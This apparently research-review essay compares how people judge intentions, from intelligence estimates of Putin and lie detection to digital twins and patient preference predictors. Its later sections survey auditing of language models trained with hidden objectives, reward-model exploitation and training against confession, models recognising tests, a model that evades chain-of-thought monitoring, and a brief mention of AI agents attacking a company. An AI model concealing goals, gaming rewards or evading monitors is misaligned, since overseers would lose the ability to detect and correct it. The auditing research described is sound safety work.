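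American officials gave different answers about when Putin decided to invade. The CIA director, William Burns, and the ambassador to Moscow, John Sullivan, met Putin's adviser Nikolai Patrushev about three months before the invasion. Massicot (2023) reports that Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, but Burns took his look to mean that the Russian military could achieve what it wanted. Burns and Sullivan told Biden that Moscow had made up its mind. Yet in December Burns said publicly that the CIA did not know whether Putin had decided to use force. Biden did not say he was convinced that Putin had decided until 18 February, six days before the attack.

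The Intercept (2022) says Putin may have decided to invade earlier than American intelligence concluded. The officials would not say what evidence they had used, so outsiders can't judge how accurately they dated his decision. If he decided in February, the autumn warnings correctly described a plan and predicted the invasion, but the intention they seemed to report was not yet firm. If he decided in the autumn, the services' later caution understated what they knew. Either way, he could have called off the attack until the last moment, and Western governments threatened sanctions to make him do so. If the threats had worked, the forecast would have looked like a false alarm even if the services had read his intention correctly.

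### Can great powers ever be sure?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks this kind of uncertainty is permanent. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), he argues that great powers can rarely, if ever, be confident that others have peaceful intentions. Only a few people know a state's intentions directly, and they can hide or misrepresent them. Rosato examines the evidence other scholars consider informative, such as a state's declarations, form of government, membership of international institutions, arms policy and past behaviour. He concludes that none of it reliably separates peaceful states from aggressive ones, because both can have reasons to do the same things. Even a correct judgement may become outdated, since leaders change their minds and eventually leave office.

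Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in an exchange of letters, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016). Glaser and Kydd have developed a theory of costly signals, which is probably the best answer to Rosato. A signal is informative if an aggressive state would lose more by sending it than a peaceful one would. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. Suppose 80% of peaceful leaders in his position would do this, but only 20% of aggressive ones. An observer who had thought Gorbachev equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive should then be 80% confident that he was peaceful. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise that to 94%. In their other work, Haas and Owen emphasise ideology, arguing that leaders judge a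 state partly by how close its ideas are to their own.

Whether 94% is enough to answer Rosato depends on how much confidence a state needs. It would be plenty for a trade agreement, but a government might reasonably want more before giving up its means of defence. The Ukrainian case does not refute him either, because the American services detected a hostile plan, and he is mainly concerned with whether a state can be sure that there isn't one. An invasion requires fuel, field hospitals and orders, which leave traces, while a peaceful intention may leave none. It is therefore usually easier to confirm that a leader is preparing an attack than that he will never attack.

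Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's intentions. It covers British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that leaders rely heavily on their own theories and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services concentrate on military capabilities. The two can therefore reach different conclusions about the same adversary. Neither uses costly signals as consistently as signaling theory suggests.

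Personal impressions have a mixed record in Yarhi-Milo's cases. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet aims were changing, and he was closer to the truth than the officials who still judged those aims by counting missiles. Burns's reading of Patrushev's look was also an impression from a meeting, though he had satellite images and intercepts to compare it with. The estimators of 1962 fit her account less well, since they gave at least as much weight to Soviet policy in earlier crises as to the weapons they could count.

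### Telling when someone is lying

Meeting a leader would help more if people could tell when he was lying. On 18 October 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy in person that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy knew this was false because he had seen photographs of the missile sites, and nothing suggests that he could have detected the lie from Gromyko's manner.

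*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. People whose jobs involve catching liars did no better than others.

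Believing people is usually sensible. If one statement in ten is a lie, someone who believes everything will be right 90% of the time, while judges with the average scores Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 60%. But someone who believes everything never catches a lie, and a government worried about a surprise attack needs to catch them.

These experiments probably understate what a verifier can do, since the judges mostly watched strangers and had little background information. Hauch and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on training and found that it improved accuracy modestly, especially when it taught people to attend to the content of statements. In *Duped* (2020), Timothy Levine similarly argues that people should pay less attention to a speaker's manner and more to how the statement fits the known facts, and should ask questions whose answers they can check. In an earlier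 study he worked on, people who recalled discovering a lie had mostly learned of it later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly ever from the liar's behaviour at the time.

### A principal who wants to be understood

Khrushchev and Putin would have lost a lot if their plans had become known too early. The principal of an AI system, by contrast, usually gets what she wants only if others understand it. She can answer questions, supply documents and object when someone misreads her. The 54% figure and the intelligence failure of September 1962 are therefore not fair guides to how well others can tell what she intends. Some principals do hide their intentions, such as a manager who tells auditors that she wants a hiring system to be fair but privately wants it to reject older applicants. A verifier would then need evidence that doesn't depend on her word.

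A leader who conceals plans is a closer parallel to an AI system that has a reason to pass its tests. Inspecting such a system's internals directly may reveal goals that the tests miss, as U-2 photographs revealed the missiles the Soviet Union had hidden in Cuba.

The estimators' other mistake can happen even with a fully cooperative principal. An investor might tell her AI system to put all her savings into one company because she wrongly believes the government has guaranteed its debts. A verifier who knows there is no guarantee may conclude that she can't really want this and that the system has misunderstood her. He would be reasoning as the French did about Putin. Unlike them, he can ask her why she wants it, and she has no reason to mislead him.

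## Language models that predict what a person will choose

A verifier who is unsure what an investor means by an instruction can ask her. But a patient in a coma can't answer, and an AI system that checked every small decision with its principal would be of little use. When asking is impossible or impractical, the verifier has to predict what the person would say, and a language model may be better placed to do this than another human. It can read thousands of her past answers or messages in seconds, and one might expect it not to project its own wishes onto her, as spouses often do.

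### Building a digital twin

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as one particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 people in the United States answered more than 500 questions over four waves of surveys. The questions took nearly two and a half hours and covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and some classic experiments on judgment. Every twin uses the same model. To create one, researchers put one person's answers into the prompt, about 128,000 characters of text, and tell the model to answer new questions as that person would.

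In early tests, the twins were 72% accurate on questions that researchers had kept out of the prompt. People who answered the same questions twice matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the twins' accuracy was 88% of people's own consistency. In another project, Park and colleagues built models of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. On a general social survey, the models' accuracy was about 85% of the participants' own consistency.

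Peng and colleagues doubted that these tests showed much insight into individuals. The Twin-2K test had not compared the twins with a model that knew only a person's demographics, and both projects used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data. So they invited the Twin-2K participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

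### What the accuracy figure hides

Peng and colleagues define accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range).

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's. The range is the distance between the ends of the scale, which is 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If a person answers 5 on that scale and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833.

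The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, which is less impressive next to simpler methods.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The language model, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

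The difference between the last two accuracy figures could easily be due to chance. The full twins achieved only about a twentieth of the possible improvement, even over a model that knew nothing about the person.

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. It rose to 0.197 when the model had all the answers, which is still weak. If answers followed a bell curve, comparing two people's twins at that correlation would correctly identify which person gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

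An example from Peng and colleagues shows how a model can score well by staying near the typical answer, even if it misses the differences between people. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Each prediction is one point off, so accuracy is again 0.833, although the model cannot tell the two people apart. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which gives the same accuracy but puts the two people in the right order.

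Some studies report much higher correlations because they compare one person's answers across many questions. These correlations can be high simply because nearly everybody shares some preferences. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across one person's answers and across different people's answers to the same question. They tested Twin-2K twins based on six language models, with accuracy ranging from 67.8% to 72.0%. The correlations were medium to large across one person's answers but mostly below 0.30 across different people's answers, where in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

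This also makes it hard to compare the twins with people who know each other. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment, predictions about a partner's opinions correlated with the partner's answers at 0.50, but some of that correlation may arise because most people agree with certain statements. Peng and colleagues did not ask partners to predict the participants' answers, so we can't tell from their results whether a husband or wife would have predicted more accurately than the twin.

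### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresent people. One is that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the one the model would give with no information about anyone than to the one the twin's own human gave.

The twins' answers were also stereotyped. When they departed from the model's usual answers, they depended heavily on demographics. On average, a full twin's answer was 13% of the scale away from the answer of a twin built only from demographics, and 25% of the scale away from the real person's answer.

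The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious habits. A verifier who relied on them would therefore probably misread a principal with strong political views more often than a moderate one.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to give answers that described people as fair and trustworthy. Their answers also showed more willingness to pay taxes for other people's health care and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. So using a language model doesn't avoid the problem of projection, because a twin's answers shift towards attitudes that the model acquired in training.

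Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. Zhang and Ma tested whether an irrelevant number would influence the twins' estimates of how many countries Africa has, as it influences people's. Twins based on one model gave the correct answer, 54, more than 99.9% of the time, even though they had instructions to answer as particular people, most of whom presumably didn't know it.

People find the twins hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to forecast the average results of five of the experiments, both for people and for their twins. The real effect on people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the forecasts in all five experiments, but the effect on the twins fell outside it in three. This is a small piece of direct evidence that people understand other people better than they understand language models, even when the models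 are imitating people. But the experts forecast averages, which can be easy to predict even when individual results are not.

### Newer models and new situations

Digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people, can predict a group's average answer correctly and still barely predict who falls above or below it. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined 12 experiments from Twin-2K, each comparing two groups of participants who saw different versions of a question. They subtracted each group's average and checked whether the twins predicted which people were above or below it. The median correlation was 0.028, and 10 of the 12 correlations were below 0.10.

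In an experiment on framing, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. The twins therefore reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation between each twin's answers and those of the person it represented was only 0.003. Matching the twins to people at random would have left the average unchanged and predicted individuals' answers almost as well.

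Wang and colleagues tested whether twins could stand in for some of the human participants in a study. The twins could not make up for a 10% shortfall in planned participants in any of the 12 experiments at their actual size.

Better models may help, but so far they have not helped much. Wang and colleagues also tested models on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where knowing a person's party should help. GPT-5.4 had an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. A newer Qwen model did slightly worse than its predecessor. Giving the models a longer description of each person did not reliably improve their estimates of how the parties differed.

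Part of the difficulty seems to be that the 500 answers contain too little information about the choices being predicted, which a more capable language model couldn't fix. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model which, unlike the twins, could learn from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people to learn from, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29.

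Answers more closely related to a choice might predict it better. When Zhang and Ma had twins predict personality scores, selected answers to closely related questions worked almost as well as everything the researchers knew about the person. A few questions about similar decisions may help predict a principal's unusual decision better than hundreds about her character.

Familiar experiments can also make twins look better than they are. People tend to keep whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, so they may have been reproducing published findings rather than imitating the people in their prompts.

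Zhang and Ma came closer to testing an unprecedented situation by using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. They added the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events to the prompts, and checked whether the models then predicted each person's survey answers more accurately. The models usually recognised the information, but their predictions hardly changed. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the prompt. The models' training data presumably covered the pandemic, so the extra information may have added little. Still, having information about the situation did not enable the models to predict how a particular person would react to it.

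### Predicting what a patient would want

Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predict a patient's treatment choices correctly only about 68% of the time, so an imperfect model could still be useful in a hospital. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and credits the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their background, their values and the treatments they would accept in various imagined illnesses. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely an unconscious patient was to want a treatment.

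Critics objected that such a predictor would treat the patient according to what similar people want rather than her own values. To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model further trained on material from the patient herself, such as emails, medical records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Doctors and relatives could ask it what she would choose and treat the answer as one piece of evidence among others.

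In April 2026 the P4 was still untested. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the P4's proposers are working on a prototype. The closest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. Its model learned to predict what people would want if their heart stopped, and its average accuracy was up to 70.6%. According to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, the model was at least as accurate as the participants' relatives.

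Whether 70.6% is a good result depends on the base rate. In the Swiss survey by Meier and colleagues, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was the same here, and if 70.6% is the percentage of correct answers, the model made about a fifth fewer errors than always predicting "yes" would have. That would be a modest success, and better than the surrogates in the stroke study, who did worse than the base rate. But the model learned from other people's answers, so the result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea more than a P4.

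Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the interviews by Park and colleagues. They argue that a P4 with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives. But the 85% is the model's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, not the share of answers it got right. If people in that study were about as consistent as those in Twin-2K, the actual accuracy was around 70%. This is close to the relatives' 68%, although the two figures come from very different questions.

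Testing a P4 on real patients would be as hard as testing relatives' predictions, and even a patient who recovers may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide. The model would predict each person's choice from older data, and researchers would compare the prediction with what the person says shortly before losing that ability. This would be much closer to a real decision than the imagined cases in most research on relatives. *Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that predictors need to account for the setting, the timing and the people around the patient, for instance in intensive care after a severe brain injury.

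### Marchegiani's dilemma

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that a P4 would be pointless even if it worked as intended. If the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, Marchegiani says, her doctors and family should look at that evidence directly. Otherwise, the model would fill the gap with patterns it learned from other people, and its answer would be no more personal than an older predictor's.

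Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice told a friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but its answer would leave out when she said this, who she said it to, and that it came up in a thoughtful conversation. If Alice had never written about anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, and her family could not tell that it was a guess.

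Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. For example, Alice may have belonged for years to a church that considers withdrawing life support a sin, and only recently told a friend about her doubts. She still expresses the old view to her family to avoid being judged. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view that appears most often, even if she no longer holds it.

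Marchegiani would rather use a system that searches the patient's messages and shows the relevant ones word for word, with their dates and sources. If the messages conflict, the patient's family and doctors decide how to weigh them. Marchegiani acknowledges that this system would expose more private information about the patient and the people the patient wrote to, and that it would not always lead to a clear decision.

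Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, in reply to earlier critics, but it begins to answer Marchegiani too. They say a P4 would infer the patient's "underlying preference structure" and apply it to circumstances the patient had never discussed. Its output could also include reasons that people can check. Their example is an email in which a patient told someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke that he himself would never want to be kept alive like that. They say that how far a model would fall back on other people's views depends on how developers train it, and that only experiments can settle the question.

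The first of these points shows a gap in the dilemma. Suppose Alice never mentioned life support, but she once gave up a well-paid job so that she could keep climbing mountains. She hated depending on her mother after breaking a leg. She also told a friend she would put up with almost anything to see her children grow up. All of this is indirect evidence of what she would want now. Marchegiani's search system could find messages about these things, since she counts a patient's values and attitude to risk as relevant. Somebody would still have to interpret them, and relatives are often bad at that. A P4 is unnecessary only if relatives do this at least as well as the model would. Researchers could test this by giving the same messages to relatives and to a model, then comparing both predictions with what the patient says.

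The results on digital twins support the other half of the dilemma more. With 500 answers in the prompt, the twins were hardly more accurate than with 14 demographic facts. A P4 that wrote in Alice's own style might likewise give her family little more than a guess about women of her age and background. This evidence is indirect, because the twins were not given anything people had written to friends and family, and few of the 500 questions had much to do with medical treatment.

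### Inferring new wishes from known values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a philosophical defence of the hope that a machine could work out a wish Alice never expressed. He starts from the fact that people care about far more than they ever show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly wants, such as staying healthy, rather than from watching the cousin deal with scorpions.

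De Font-Reaulx argues that values generally fit together in this way. People want many things because they expect them to lead to other things they want, so an observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can derive others. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference she expects the outcome to make to xᵢ, something else she cares about.

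His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks the vaccine will reduce her risk from 30% to 10%. The expected value is −30 without the vaccine and −10 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 20 to her even if she gets no pleasure from the injection. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer can also reason in the other direction, from the vaccination to her wish not to have the flu, but has to assume that she is acting sensibly, since behaviour alone does not determine goals.

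If de Font-Reaulx is right, a verifier can sometimes know what a principal wants in a situation nobody has faced. He thinks this is how people can be sure others would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe. He argues that statistical methods would fail there because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

The scorpion and the catastrophe are easy cases because almost everything a person cares about counts against them. The observer only needs to know that the cousin values his health, not how much. Alice's case is harder because her values conflict. Suppose that staying alive to see her children is worth 60 to her and losing her independence is worth −50. The total is +10, so she would want life support. If seeing her children is worth 45 instead, the total is −5, and she would not. An observer who misjudges one of her values by a quarter can therefore get her decision wrong, even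 though he understands what she cares about and why.

People also depart from the calculation. In a vaccine scenario used by Zhang and Ma, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, probably because causing harm feels worse to them than allowing it. Among twins based on five of the language models, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. De Font-Reaulx could reply that people who refuse value not causing harm, and that this value belongs in the formula like any other. That may be so, but an observer would have to learn of this value from people's choices, because he could not derive it from their wish to stay healthy.

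The twins' poor results do not refute de Font-Reaulx, since he wants models that explicitly represent why a person values something, and the twins were based mostly on personality tests. A fairer test would be to ask people for their reasons and what they would give up for each thing they care about, then measure how well a model predicts their choice in a new situation.

Even then, researchers would have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a patient who refuses medication through a drip because she is terrified of needles. They think a predictor should disregard the fear and recommend the treatment that fits her deeper values. If researchers scored the predictor against what she would have chosen, they would count that recommendation as a mistake.

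## Auditors searching for a model's hidden objective

Researchers who predict people's choices usually have to accept each person's answer as the truth, even if she is confused or insincere. With a language model, researchers can train a goal into the model, so they know the right answer before they ask other researchers to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

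Their model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, made by the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. A language model that pursues high scores for their own sake will exploit the reward model's mistakes, and Marks and colleagues deliberately gave their model this motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

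The model also acted on biases that this further training had left out, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. An observer who saw only the recipes might conclude that the model likes chocolate for its own sake, which is the greedy reading Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Four teams and a known answer

Four teams looked for the objective without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained the model. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found it. They searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal what it normally concealed, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the study's prompting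 techniques, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. Its limited access is the obvious explanation, but a single team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Later experiments with automated auditors make limited access the more likely explanation, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Someone verifying a person's intentions has no equivalent of that data, which would be a searchable copy of everything the person had ever read, along with a record of what others had praised and punished them for.

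Researchers can count successes and failures because they know the answer. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether it has no hidden goal or they missed it. Developers choose a model's training data and scoring rules, but they have no record of the goals that result. Even knowing the model's full algorithm would not let them determine its goals without further assumptions. Investigators of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had no planted goal to check their conclusions against.

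The nearest experimental equivalent with people is a study of lying, in which researchers know which statements are false because they told the participants when to lie. But an instruction to tell one lie is very different from a lasting motive. An undercover agent is a closer equivalent because his employer knows what he is secretly trying to find out, though even the employer may not know whether he does it for the money.

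### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language model that took their place. It could question the target, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it had fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies of the auditor and combined the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had developed the auditor on the same game they used to test it.

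Sheshadri and colleagues tested automated auditors on many more targets. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. A small Claude model investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

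| What the auditor could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from another automated testing program | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many replies that the target had to continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the target wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
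| Many passages of plain text that the target continued | 58.0% |

These rates are less impressive than they look because the auditor had ten guesses. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time without asking any questions. The auditor did not have the list, so its chance of guessing correctly by luck was presumably much lower, but the exact figure is unknown.

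The three best methods did not require access to the target's internal activity. Methods that required it helped with some models, but on average they made the auditor less successful with models given the stronger training against confessing.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% when the target had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these models is more like a future system that conceals something, so neither figure predicts how often an auditor would succeed with such a system.

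Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence but misread it. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The reports described this directly, but the auditor took it for flattery. The adjustment meant to increase honesty often made targets admit to faults they did not have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating.

### Putting internal states into words

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A developer can record all of them but can't tell what they mean, much as a neurologist can't tell from a brain scan what a patient is thinking. Several recent methods translate activations into words.

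Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. It could recover a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at the word without stating it. One weakness is that a question can suggest its own answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training can also give an activation oracle blind spots for particular concepts.

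Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine a model's activations instead of asking it questions. They train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the better the description scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors with these descriptions, but without access to the training data, found the model's planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations.

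In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, which linked the chocolate to a known bias of reward models. Reading the motive directly from the model is an advance, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time.

The descriptions often contain false details. For instance, when the model reads about Korean historical records, a description may name a source that the text never mentions. An auditor can catch this by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur in many descriptions and test them by other methods. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but also found that training the describing model for longer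 can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They estimate how much an activation would raise a model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts so the result doesn't depend on one context. The highest-scoring words show which topics are ready to appear in the model's output, even if they never do. In the model trained to please reward models, these words included "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick".

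An auditor still has to interpret such words. The researchers knew what they had trained into the first model, but someone who didn't might see "bias" and think the model was trying to avoid it.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the thoughts that people can report and reason with, as distinct from most of the brain's processing, which people are unaware of. They take no position on whether models have experiences. If the comparison holds, the method gives a verifier access to the kind of thoughts that a person could keep private. But it captures this part of the model's processing only roughly, and could easily miss a goal that influenced behaviour through other processing.

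### Models that recognise a test

An audit of a model's behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models a mix of records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by how often the model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. These scores measure what models can do when asked, and models may not consider the question otherwise.

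Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations showed signs that it suspected a test in 16% of cases, though it never mentioned this in writing. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations.

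Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same. Their measure can therefore help compare two tests, but a figure of 16% doesn't mean that the model thought it was in a test 16% of the time.

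The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed internal representations such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

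An outside evaluator once declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised that it was being tested. The evaluator learned little about the model's goals but knew not to trust the result, whereas the relatives who predicted patients' wishes were often confident when they were wrong.

### A less revealing chain of thought

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text, known as a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Reading it is like hearing a person think aloud, and either account may be incomplete.

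On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's technical report, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this usefulness as how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. The report describes a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

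OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. It avoided detection in some tests where researchers pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that it concealed reasoning inside unrelated text. The most worrying results come from tests where the model was instructed to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do this, not that it tends to.

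OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra revealing less rather than misbehaving less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

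How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on the model's design, so a new model can be harder to read than the one released a few months earlier. Human minds may be hard to read, but they don't change this quickly. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

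### Whether machines are easier to inspect

Despite these difficulties, a verifier can copy an AI system, run it again under slightly different conditions, and record everything that happens inside it, none of which anyone can do to a person. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue similarly in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that, with suitable legal requirements, investigators could detect discrimination far more easily when an algorithm is involved, because they could examine the whole decision process. Günther and Kasirzadeh's point about explaining decisions by their mechanism supports the same conclusion.

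An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much this access can help. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave an odd number. When they added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then altered its activations to represent a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward, and it gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the reward was influencing the answers.

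Each of Milgram's participants took part in only one version of his study, so comparing versions can't show whether a particular man who obeyed would have stopped if the experimenter had left the room. A researcher could put the same model through every version without it remembering any of the others, which nobody could do with Milgram's participants.

The people who run these experiments still have to decide what to test and how to interpret the results. Their prior expectations come largely from experience with other people and may mislead them about machines. In a study by Peng and colleagues, for example, experts forecast people's average answers better than they forecast the average answers of language models imitating those people.

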